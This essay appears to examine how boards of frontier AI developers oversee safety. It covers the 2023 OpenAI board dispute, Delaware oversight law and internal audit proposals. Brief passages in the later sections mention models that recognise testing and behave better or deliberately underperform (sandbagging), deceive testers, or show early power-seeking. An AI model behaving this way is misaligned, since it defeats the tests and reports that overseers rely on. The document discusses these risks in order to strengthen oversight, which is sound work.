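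Press accounts differ on how long Sutskever spent gathering evidence for the memo. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports about a year, whereas Gold and Delouya wrote of "months". In his deposition, Sutskever said he collected the supporting screenshots because the directors had asked for them. A year of collecting would look like preparation for a campaign against Altman, while answering the directors' request would look more like part of an inquiry, and it was probably some of both. Reuters also reported his testimony that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

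Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors because he feared Altman would end their discussions, and he used a form of disappearing email in case it leaked. These precautions protected him and Murati, but they also kept the memo from the people best placed to point out its mistakes.

Some of the memo was based on Sutskever's own experience. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how OpenAI would run. Much of the rest was second-hand. Sutskever wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to lead, for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. He also did not check Murati's claim about Brockman's departure from an earlier employer. When Eddy asked why, he said, "It didn't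 occur to me."

Sutskever's knowledge of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute was just as indirect. The screenshots were Murati's, and he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the review panel or whether Altman had wanted it to. He thought at the time that he knew, but testified, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist as well as a director. If he didn't know whether one of the company's main models had passed the company's safety review, directors who visited for board meetings had little chance of knowing.

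He had suggested in the memo that readers might talk to certain other employees, but he knew of no director who did. He told Eddy that second-hand knowledge could be very useful and was also "an invitation for further investigation". He did not retract the Turbo claim and said he had learned no facts that changed his view of it.

Murati also told directors herself that she had doubts about Altman's leadership, and she reportedly sent memos questioning his management to both the board and Altman. The independent directors could therefore believe that two of the company's most senior executives had confirmed each other's accounts. They had on some points, but where Sutskever was repeating what Murati had told him, his account did not independently confirm hers.

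### What Murati was complaining about

Murati testified that her criticism of Altman was about management, and she did not see it mainly as a warning about safety. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her in a very hard job.

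Murati also wanted Altman back after his dismissal. According to Robertson and colleagues, she testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. This seems at odds with Sutskever's account of their long discussions about removing Altman. But Murati could have discussed his removal without recommending it, or favoured it until she saw how the directors went about it. She said the problems with Altman continued after he returned, so she does not seem to have decided her complaints were wrong.

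The directors could reasonably take Murati's evidence more seriously than she did. An executive who hears two versions of a decision may be frustrated but can ask the general counsel which is right, while a board that hears only one version may rely on it when a model is released. Behavior that Murati regarded as bad management could therefore be a safety problem for the directors, whether or not she meant to report one.

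Her evidence weakens any claim that OpenAI's technical leaders had warned the board that a particular model posed an imminent danger. Toner has also disputed speculation that a technological advance had frightened the directors.

### Why the directors could not check

Altman largely controlled what reached the board. The employees who could contradict him worked for him, and the outside directors had no staff or audit unit of their own to find out who was right. To check the claim about GPT-4 Turbo, for example, a director would first have had to learn that people disagreed about whether the model needed a review, and then question Kwon or members of the panel, who might have told Altman. Murati settled the matter to her own satisfaction by asking Kwon, but she knew what to ask only because Altman had spoken to her.

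Employees who fear for their positions may not tell directors that such a dispute exists. Sutskever titled one part of his memo "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". It covered meetings between Murati and Altman that another employee, Diane Yoon, had attended, but Sutskever never asked Yoon what had happened, so the alleged retaliation is unproven. His own secrecy is better evidence of fear, because he acted on that fear. It doesn't prove that Altman would have retaliated, but executives who expect retaliation may keep quiet even if they are wrong.

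The directors' distrust grew out of many small incidents as well as the well-known ones. McCauley testified about "many, many smaller interactions" that made her doubt whether she could trust what Altman told the board. Toner said in 2024 that Altman could offer an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each one. Some of those explanations may have been true, but the directors had no independent way to check them, so Altman had no good way to clear himself. After enough incidents, the directors stopped believing him, although they had not established what happened in most of them.

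### Did the directors do enough?

Eddy's questions at Sutskever's deposition suggested another explanation, that the directors knew little because they had not done their job well. She asked how often Toner and McCauley attended board meetings in person and how well they knew OpenAI's operations. Sutskever said they attended in person "from time to time" and seemed to have "some familiarity" with the operations, though he found this hard to assess. He had rarely dealt with either of them in 2023 before the discussions about Altman.

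The case against the directors is strongest for autumn 2023. Field and Lopatto reported from Toner's deposition that the board did not let Altman or Brockman tell their side and did not pull their personnel files. Altman told the court that when the directors informed him of the decision, he said, "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it" (Lopatto, 2026). The directors replied that it was too late to stop it. WilmerHale similarly criticized the lack of a full inquiry.

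The directors' best defence is again the risk of alerting Altman. That was a good reason not to show him the memo at once, and it may also explain why they didn't approach employees who reported to him. But the memo rested so heavily on one executive's screenshots that they needed some confirmation from people other than that executive and the memo's author. They could have checked one important claim shortly before the vote, for example by asking Kwon about the one that involved him. This would have risked a leak, but they would have known before voting whether he backed the claim.

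The defence is weaker for the preceding year. If the launch of ChatGPT alarmed the board, as Zilis says, the directors could have responded by ordering management to notify them in writing before every major release. They could also have asked directly for the review panel's decisions. Each director had a legal right to inspect the company's records, but there is no public sign that any of them used it. Asking questions in writing would also have produced written answers, so there would be less argument today about what Altman had said.

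More persistent directors might well have learned about ChatGPT and the Startup Fund, since the main complaint in both cases is that Altman left something out. But if Hagey's account is right, the directors had already received a false answer about the three GPT-4 enhancements. They could have asked Altman again and received the same answer, so they needed to see the panel's decisions for themselves or hear from someone who had.

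## What does the law require of directors when the product may be dangerous?

Directors of a Delaware company have a legal duty to try to get the information they need to supervise it. Lawyers call this the duty of oversight, or the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a health care company. Directors can breach it by never setting up a system that reports the company's central risks to the board, or by setting one up and then ignoring its warnings. Either way, shareholders who sue must show that the directors acted in bad faith, which is so hard that most of these claims fail before trial.

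### The Caremark case

The best-known account of directors' duty of oversight comes from a case in which the judge found no wrongdoing by the directors. Government programmes often paid the bills of Caremark International's patients, and federal law restricted payments to doctors for referring them. After a federal investigation, a Caremark subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to mail fraud, and the company agreed to pay more than $160 million. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice what employees were doing, and the two sides settled for little more than a promise of closer supervision. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), the judge, William Allen, approved these modest terms because he thought the claims "extremely weak".

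An older precedent favoured directors even more. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoing. Allen read that decision narrowly. In his view, directors may assume employees are honest until they have grounds to suspect deception, but they must still try in good faith to make sure a reporting system exists and gives them timely, accurate information. He left the system's level of detail to the board's judgment and accepted that even a well-designed system would sometimes fail.

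Allen would hold directors liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, partly because he feared that a stricter rule would keep capable people off boards. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and treated oversight as part of a director's duty of loyalty. That classification matters, according to Patrick Meson, a corporate counsel at a New York investment bank, because Delaware companies can and routinely do shield their directors from damages for carelessness, but cannot do so for disloyalty. Shareholders seeking damages therefore usually have to prove that directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

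Allen also wrote that judges should not review the content of a board's decision, even one they consider "stupid" or "egregious", if the directors reached it in good faith through a rational process. Directors must try to find out about dangers, but they have wide freedom to accept them within the law. If a board heard that a new model could help someone build a weapon, discussed the danger carefully and released the model anyway, the directors would have a strong defence unless the release broke some law.

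### Ice cream and aircraft

Courts almost always dismissed oversight claims at an early stage until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose listeria-contaminated ice cream had killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court reinstated a claim that the directors had set up no reasonable system to monitor food safety, a "mission critical" risk for a company that makes ice cream (Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019).

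According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety and no schedule for discussing it, and no rule required management to report on it. Management had received reports with warning signs, but there was no record in the minutes that it had passed them on. The directors heard some favourable news about food safety but did not get the important reports that gave a much worse picture.

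Two years later, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to the 737 MAX in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). One of these planes had crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. In both crashes, new flight-control software that relied on a single sensor had forced the plane's nose down.

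Zurn had to accept the shareholders' detailed allegations as true at that stage. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety, and that the audit committee, which handled risk, never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX during its development. The directors had approved the aircraft in August 2011, and three people at the meeting said that no director asked whether fitting larger engines to an existing design was safe. Boeing's engineers could take concerns to an internal Safety Review Board, but it consisted of mid-level managers and had no link to the directors.

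The chief executive first wrote to the directors a week after the first crash, and told them the fleet was safe. Attendance at the board's first call about the crash was optional. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay their own investigation, and the second crash followed within weeks. Zurn found that the shareholders had a plausible case both that the board had no system for monitoring safety and that it had ignored the warning of the first crash. The directors argued that they had followed the Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft, but she replied that a company can comply with its regulator's rules while its board has no safety system of its own.

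Neither ruling held the directors liable. Boeing's board settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. Blue Bell's case went to trial in early 2026. An executive testified that Blue Bell had found possible listeria in 2011 and that the then chief executive stopped further testing and sold the products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). But Paul Kruse, the former chief executive, testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed safety inspection reports, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). In April, after the trial ended, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would probably win, although their testimony about the reporting system had surprised the court.

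### What a board can do to protect itself

Boeing faced another oversight suit after a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, causing minor injuries. Workers had removed the four bolts that held it in place and hadn't put them back or recorded their removal. Zurn, by then a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, returned to the lower court to hear the case and dismissed it in August 2026.

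Since 2018, Boeing's board had formed a safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, and management now presented on safety risks at every board meeting, as Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises companies, noted. The shareholders' 95 pages of allegations treated almost every one of the resulting reports as a warning the board had ignored. Zurn rejected this approach, writing that "If everything is a red flag, then nothing is."

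*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and colleagues, sets out what now counts as a warning. Directors must actually have seen it, and the need to act must have been so clear that ignoring it implies they consciously disregarded their duty. The warning must also concern misconduct similar to whatever later caused the harm. Routine business risks do not count.

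This test is hard to meet, as the reports on "stamping" show. Stamping is how Boeing's workers certify that they have finished a manufacturing step and record which parts they have removed and replaced. In 2022 and 2023, the board received reports that the company had been breaking the rules on stamping for years. Zurn found that the reports did not reveal a need for the board to act, although the problem sounds similar to what went wrong with the door plug. Management was working on the violations and telling the board about its efforts, even though they had produced little improvement.

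Courts do not always give directors this much latitude. In a 2025 case about Regions Bank, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick let a claim proceed against directors who allegedly took a year and a half to end illegal practices while they looked for ways to replace the revenue. She also treated a former executive's complaint as a red flag and considered several weaker warnings together. Yim and colleagues consider her approach broader than Zurn's. The facts also differed, because McCormick thought the bank's directors had chosen to let the illegality continue.

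### The test at an AI company

No court has ruled on a frontier AI developer's board that has no safety committee, receives no regular safety reports, and hears about test results only when executives decide to mention them. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about any kind of AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

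The best claim against these directors would be that they had no reporting system. Their position closely resembles that of Blue Bell's directors, who also left safety to management's discretion. A court would probably accept that model safety is mission critical to a company that sells little besides its models. The directors could not easily defend themselves by pointing to a staff review panel, because Boeing had one in 2018. OpenAI's directors in 2023 knew about the deployment safety board, but they depended largely on Altman to tell them what it had decided.

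But the directors could defeat this claim fairly easily. If they created a committee that met regularly and received safety reports from management, they would probably have done enough to show good faith, even if the chief executive chose what went into the reports. Such a committee might have changed little at OpenAI, where the main complaint was that the information Altman gave the board was incomplete or wrong. Directors may assume that their executives are honest unless they have reason to suspect deception. OpenAI's directors arguably had such a reason once Toner learned that the panel had approved one GPT-4 enhancement rather than three. But they eventually dismissed Altman, so it would be hard to argue that they consciously did nothing.

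A claim that directors ignored warnings would be weaker still unless the warnings were specific, because AI models can fail in very different ways. If a board had read that a model was good at hacking, that would hardly count as a warning that the same model would later give a user dangerous medical advice. General statements that AI might be catastrophic would support the claim even less, since directors of these companies hear them all the time.

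Evidence that the tests themselves don't work is a warning that deserves more attention. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published on CLS Blue Sky Blog, law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that when companies use AI to monitor their own compliance, a fall in the number of alerts can be as worrying as a rise. Directors are not liable for missing a warning that the system never produced, but they may be liable if they learn that it is missing problems and keep relying on it. The same reasoning should apply to a developer's safety tests. If staff told the board that a model could recognise when they were testing it and behave better, the directors would have a poor excuse for accepting the next clean result without question.

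Shareholders might have an easier case against an executive who kept a bad result from the board. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held in a case about McDonald's that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. A part-time director can often claim not to have known about a problem, but an executive in charge of safety can hardly do so if it was in their own files.

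All these claims also depend on the company having lost money. Shareholders who bring an oversight claim sue on the company's behalf, to recover what the directors' failure cost it. Boeing lost billions of dollars after the 737 MAX crashes. If an AI model seriously harmed outsiders and the developer never had to pay for it, its shareholders would have little to recover.

### Thin regulation, thin duty

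Most of the successful claims about dangerous products come from heavily regulated industries, such as food, aircraft and medicines. In September 2025, for example, the court let a claim proceed against the leaders of a pharmaceutical company (Bonadurer, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*). In these industries, a regulator has already decided which risks matter and what a company must do about them, so shareholders can point to a rule that the company broke.

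Allen's opinion contains the same limit. He wanted reporting systems to inform directors about both business performance and legal compliance, but he mentioned liability only for losses "caused by non-compliance with applicable legal standards". Judges have kept to this distinction. In *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, a memo on the 2026 ruling published on Mondaq, the law firm Skadden explains that directors have discretion in managing business risk but no discretion to disobey clear legal obligations.

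The closest precedent for AI may be a 2022 case about the software company SolarWinds. Hackers had used its product to break into its customers' systems. The court accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company, but it dismissed the claim because the shareholders had not shown that the directors let the company break the law. The judge said that one might have to "envision an extreme hypothetical" before directors would be liable for failing to oversee a pure business risk.

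*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, argues that some AI risks are extreme enough to qualify under that phrase. It suggests that courts might look at how heavily the company relies on the technology, how widespread the risk is and whether non-binding standards call for companies to address it. A frontier developer would do badly on all three. The 2026 Boeing opinion also leaves some room, since Zurn described a red flag as a sign that the company was breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". But these are arguments about what a court could do, and the shareholders lost in the case that the Harvard paper relies on.

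Meson is more confident. He points out that no federal statute tells companies how to govern their AI systems, and argues that Delaware's duty of oversight fills the gap. He expects courts to eventually measure directors against the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, much as they came to use its earlier cybersecurity standard. This may well happen in negligence cases, where the question is whether a company took reasonable care. The framework would help less in an oversight case, because directors can fall short of a good standard without acting in bad faith. Meson also concedes that there is not yet a body of court decisions citing the framework.

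The lack of rules puts directors at a disadvantage because they have no baseline for overseeing AI. *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, by the law firm Akin, observes that regulation provides a baseline in other areas, such as financial reporting, and that directors who meet it can reasonably expect to avoid liability. Without one for AI, cautious directors may do more than a court would demand. Less cautious directors face little risk of liability, because shareholders must still prove bad faith.

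These cases suggest that the duty is strongest where a company breaks existing law, though even there it is far from strict. After the door-plug accident, the Federal Aviation Administration audited Boeing and alleged 97 instances of noncompliance, but the directors still won. Frontier AI companies are subject to general laws, such as those on fraud and consumer protection, and some states have begun to pass AI-specific laws. Each new legal obligation on a developer would give its directors something specific to oversee, and would give its shareholders a stronger claim if the directors failed to oversee it. Where no law governs the training or release of a dangerous model, a board that has a working committee and decides to take the risk is very unlikely to be liable.

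### Public benefit corporations

Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI's business, have a broader duty on paper because they must balance other interests against shareholders' returns. A board that ignored safety to save money would be neglecting part of that duty, even if no regulation required it to act.

This duty is hard to enforce. Delaware's statute protects directors whose balancing decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Directors who had read the safety reports and had no personal stake in the outcome would probably be protected, because reasonable people disagree so much about AI risk that some would defend almost any release.

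Shareholders in a private company need at least 2% of its shares to sue over the balance. If the company is worth $500 billion, that is a $10 billion holding. Holders of stakes that large are mostly founders, big investors and business partners, who stand to gain from a fast release. If the company listed its shares, the threshold would fall to $2 million, so a pension fund or a wealthy critic could bring a case. Shareholders with smaller holdings can bring an ordinary oversight claim, but they would again face the problem of proving bad faith.

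### Charities

A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are usually the general public, so the state's attorney general is the main person who can sue its directors for neglecting its purpose. Fellow directors can sometimes sue too, and donors occasionally try, as Musk did without success.

For OpenAI, this may be the strongest of the three duties. An attorney general could argue that reckless releases betray the charity's purpose of benefiting all of humanity, without having to show that OpenAI lost money or broke an AI law. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also have practical leverage, which they used to get commitments from OpenAI when it restructured in 2025. Still, OpenAI's purpose is so broad that directors could defend most decisions as serving it, including releasing a risky model before a less careful competitor did.

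An attorney general also has many other responsibilities and can decline to act, and the public generally cannot force the office to bring a case. The office's lawyers may know even less about a model's safety than the directors do. Anthropic has no parent charity, so its directors do not face this kind of enforcement, although state officials can still apply ordinary consumer and business law to the company.

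### The people harmed

None of these duties gives people injured by an AI system a claim. In 2021, Zurn called the people who died in the crashes and their families the primary victims, but explained that corporate law recognises "another set of victims: Boeing as an enterprise, and its stockholders". The oversight claim belonged to Boeing, so the settlement was for the company's losses, not the families'.

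Under the statute, directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the people the company affects, but owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Members of the public are in a similar position with a charity. They can complain to the attorney general, who decides whether to act.

An injured person could not get around this by buying shares afterward, either. Delaware generally requires shareholders who sue on a company's behalf to have owned their shares when the wrong occurred, and any money they won would go to the company. Injured people can sue the developer itself under ordinary liability law, which may make it pay for the harm. Those cases usually depend on the product and the company's conduct, so a developer could lose without any court deciding whether its directors had tried to learn of the danger.

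## How can a board get safety information it can trust?

In 2023, OpenAI's directors got most of what they knew about safety from the chief executive. Banks and other large companies have long had the same problem. Many companies respond by separating the people who take risks from the people who check those risks, and by letting some of the checkers report directly to the board.

### The three lines model

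The usual way to organise this is the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors maintains. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could use it.

The teams that build and test AI models form the first line. They are closest to the risks, so they are responsible for managing them, under an executive such as the chief technology officer. The second line is a risk function, which challenges those teams' work and supplies expertise they lack. It might ask why a team tested a model's hacking skills with only a few simple prompts. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board. It tests whether the rest of the system works.

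The board hears separately from the risk function and from internal audit. The chief risk officer reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee on how large the risks are. The head of internal audit reports to the board's audit committee on how far directors can trust the chief risk officer's reports.

Most listed companies use the model. In a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their company had adopted it, as did 96% of those at financial institutions. But Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. However, the sample was small, and managers' perceptions may not match the actual risk. Other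 studies link internal audit to better fraud prevention, but detecting fraud is quite different from judging whether an AI model is dangerous.

Critics of the model argue that risk staff often sit too close to the people making the money and lack the skill to challenge them. Risk staff may not realise that they see only what the teams building the systems choose to show them. When several groups share responsibility for a risk, each may assume that another has dealt with it. Schuett takes these as reasons to set the model up carefully rather than to reject it. That is reasonable, but a company could adopt the right structure and still gain very little from it.

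### Where a bad test result can get lost

Suppose an evaluator at an AI company finds that a new model can carry out most of a serious cyberattack without human help. If the company has no internal audit, the finding might pass through four people before it reaches the directors.

Before a worrying test result can reach the board, the evaluator has to report it to the research lead. Evaluators often belong to the team that built the model and may want it released. They might rerun the test until they get a reassuring result, or dismiss the first result as a fluke.

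The research lead then writes up the test for the risk function, and vague rules leave the lead a lot of discretion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the published safety frameworks of twelve developers and found that most define dangerous capabilities in terms such as "meaningful uplift", without specifying how much help is meaningful. A lead who wants to meet a launch date can sincerely conclude that the model's help is not meaningful. The risk function then reads that the model is below the threshold and may never see the test itself.

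If the risk function finds a problem, it has to persuade the chief executive. At OpenAI, much of the risk function's work falls to the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving a release, testing further or strengthening the protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and Stelling and colleagues note that leadership can also decide without the group. Members who expect a rejection may ask for less than they think necessary.

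The chief executive can also receive the result intact and discount it. Several developers measure risk partly against what competitors have released, so an executive can accept that the model is dangerous and still approve it because a rival's model is about as dangerous.

Finally, someone has to report safety results to the directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and reverse decisions, but only if its members know there is something to ask about. If they receive a paper explaining why management approved the release, the cyberattack result may be in an appendix or missing altogether. Under the policy Anthropic had in 2025, its board received the company's reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards along with the decision. This is better because directors can compare the decision with the evidence, though they still depend on whoever wrote the reports.

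Even if nobody lies, each person who passes on test results may leave out a little of the alarming detail for a defensible reason, and the directors may end up reading that testing raised no major concerns.

The evaluator might also have had nothing to report, because the company never tested for the capability or because the model recognised the test and deliberately performed worse, which researchers call sandbagging. Improving how findings reach the board addresses neither problem unless someone who handles those findings also examines the tests.

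### An illustration with numbers

A second route makes bad news more likely to reach the board. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links through management passes on bad news with probability 0.8. The company then adds a separate channel with two steps, in which internal auditors learn of the problem and then tell the board, and each step also has a probability of 0.8.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that the board hears |
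|---|---|---|
| Four links through management | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 41% |
| The same four links, each improved to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 66% |
| Four links at 0.8 plus the audit channel, both relying on the evaluator's first report | 0.8 × (1 − 0.488 × 0.2) | 72% |
| Four links at 0.8 plus an independent audit channel | 1 − (0.590 × 0.36) | 79% |

If the two channels are independent, the board misses the information only when both fail. Management's chain fails 59% of the time and the audit channel 36%, so both fail about 21% of the time. If the auditors depend on the evaluator's report, neither channel can work unless the evaluator reports, which happens 80% of the time. After that, the board misses the information only if at least one of the three remaining links through management fails (48.8%) and the auditors also fail to pass it on (20%).

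In this example, adding either kind of audit channel helps more than halving the failure rate of every link through management. But if every channel starts with the same evaluator's report, the board's chance of learning about the problem cannot exceed 80%, however many channels the company adds. To raise that limit, the auditors need a way to find the problem themselves, such as access to the test logs or the model.

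The 79% figure is probably too high, because pressure before a big launch can affect managers and auditors at the same time, so even the separate channel would not be fully independent. But the second channel may improve the first, since managers have less reason to hold back bad news if they expect the directors to hear it anyway. The arithmetic also covers only whether news arrives, and a softened result can reach the board and still mislead it.

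### The case for internal audit

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that developers should set up this second channel. At the time, none of them appeared to have done so for AI risk.

Much of his case concerns the tests. Auditors could examine how a company decides which capabilities to test, and compare its choices with other developers'. They could use early results to predict later ones, which would give some idea of how far laboratory tests apply elsewhere. If they had the technical skill, they could check whether a model deceives its testers. They could also sit in when staff discuss the results and challenge convenient interpretations. This last step may be the most useful, because people often soften bad news in conversation before anyone writes it down, and an auditor who reads only the final report would get the softened version.

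Auditors could also check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Pausing a model is so expensive that staff have a strong incentive to decide the safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether people take compliance seriously or just tick boxes.

He thinks it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed at OpenAI in 2023. An auditor who could read the review panel's decisions might at least have told the directors how many GPT-4 enhancements the panel had approved. But some of the directors' distrust came from what Altman allegedly told one colleague about another, and no auditor would normally look into that.

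Schuett concedes that auditing causes delays. He thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in OpenAI's six months of safety work on GPT-4, which could have delayed the release by more weeks or months. He argues that delay can be in the company's interest, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example is weak support for auditing, because an auditor checking for dangerous capabilities would have had little reason to catch a wrong answer. A company that delays a dangerous model may greatly benefit the public but still lose customers to a competitor.

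He also accepts that management can capture internal audit. The auditors formally answer to the board, but executives can influence them informally, and research in other industries suggests that staying independent is a constant struggle. He therefore wants outside auditors and testers as well.

The last limit Schuett discusses is a shortage of skills. Internal auditors have traditionally worked on finance, and few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. He recommends training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. Until a company has such people, its auditors may be able to confirm that a team completed a safety report but not judge whether the report makes sense.

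Because few people have the skills to oversee safety testing, a company is more likely to capture its overseers. The people best able to challenge a company's tests often helped to design them, and they may have friends on the testing team, shares in the company and hopes of returning to research. Recruiting them adds expertise but makes the oversight somewhat less independent.

### Putting internal audit into practice

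*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) turns Schuett's general case for internal audit into choices about what to audit, who should do it, how often, and what the auditors may see. The proposal also responds to a European code of practice that asks developers to make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance.

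Auditors can examine a model directly, for instance to check whether its safeguards block harmful requests. This gives the best evidence about danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date as users find new ways around the safeguards. Auditing the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, is easier because many ordinary computer security methods apply. Auditing how people make decisions, including whether bad results reach the board, is the cheapest option, but good procedures can hide bad practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and plans for handling incidents, but it had not fixed known weaknesses in its software. Gomez and colleagues therefore see value in combining all three kinds of audit.

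For staffing, they think the best balance is a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists. Employees know how the company works and can handle secret material inside its security systems, while outsiders add expertise and credibility. A new company could also start by hiring an outside firm to do all its internal audit work and build its own team later, as the British bank Monzo did between 2018 and 2024.

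Timing the audits is harder. Companies in most industries audit their highest-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual audits. They suggest annual audits for governance, which changes slowly, and more frequent ones for a few fast-moving risks. Auditors could also complete a quick review within six to eight weeks of an unexpected event, and software could monitor some controls continuously. Even a quick review would take about half the time between releases, so directors would have to ask for it early or be willing to delay a launch.

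An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditors can access. They can learn what a company intends to do from its policies and organisation charts, but they need interviews and incident records to learn what staff actually do. To judge whether the technical safeguards work, they need test results, logs and sometimes the model itself. Each person with access adds to the risk that the model will be stolen, and a stolen model could do great harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, time limits and close monitoring. OpenAI did something similar when it let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, read the internal reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate.

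Companies can also keep the most sensitive material from outside specialists and let them rely on answers from staff. METR, another outside evaluator, worked partly this way when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models committing sabotage. Anthropic supplied written answers and interviews, and METR rated how strong the evidence was. This is much safer for the company's secrets, but it brings back part of the original problem because the reviewers depend on what the company tells them. Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors tell the board when limited access means they can offer only limited assurance.

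Their proposal compares options carefully but does not test them. They do not describe a developer that has tried the full arrangement, so it is unknown how well auditors would cope with the speed and secrecy of frontier AI.

### Other routes to the directors

A board can direct safety information to a risk committee, whose members can meet often enough to follow the subject, ask for the same measurements each time and notice when one is missing. They can also coordinate the reports from risk staff, auditors and outside testers, which may otherwise overlap or overwhelm the board. But a committee that hears only from management still depends on what management chooses to report.

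A senior safety officer can shorten the reporting chain by going straight to the directors. The officer should be able to meet them without the chief executive present, and the chief executive should not be able to dismiss the officer or cut their pay without the board's agreement. The officer also needs some independence from the decisions they report on, because someone who has approved a release has a reason to defend it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer approved relevant training and release decisions and also oversaw the policy itself. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make risk decisions or check them. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the technical strategy and execution of its safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny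 grows* (2025). Someone in that role can tell directors a great deal about the framework but is badly placed to judge whether it works.

Staff need a way to reach the board when the problem is their own manager. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire anyone who objects. He proposes internal audit as a contact point, because it is independent of management and can keep dangerous technical details inside the company.

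Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promised to protect them from retaliation. Complaints about that officer could go to directors through a separate route. That route is important, but most complaints would still go first to someone who helped make the decisions. The company could also break its promise, which is one reason to protect whistleblowers by law.

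A board that invites staff to report concerns also needs someone, such as an auditor or an outside lawyer, who can discreetly check their claims. OpenAI's directors had nobody like that in 2023.

Outside evaluators can repeat a test or run their own, so they are the board's best hope of getting information that doesn't depend on the company's evaluator. In his earlier article, Schuett notes that they may lack context, that companies may withhold sensitive information from them, and that they usually see a model at only one point in time. If management chooses the evaluators, sets their questions and edits their report, the directors get another version of management's account. The board's committee could instead appoint the evaluators and receive their findings directly. No developer in the twelve-company assessment committed to letting outside evaluators write their findings without interference.

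### What twelve developers have put in writing

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, published the assessment in December 2025 and later revised it. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher made the first assessment of the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

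Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance was 20%, but a company that copied the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 75%, a wider gap than in any other area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle in governance may be getting companies to adopt existing practices, since they can borrow committees and auditors from other industries, while good methods for measuring some AI risks don't yet exist.

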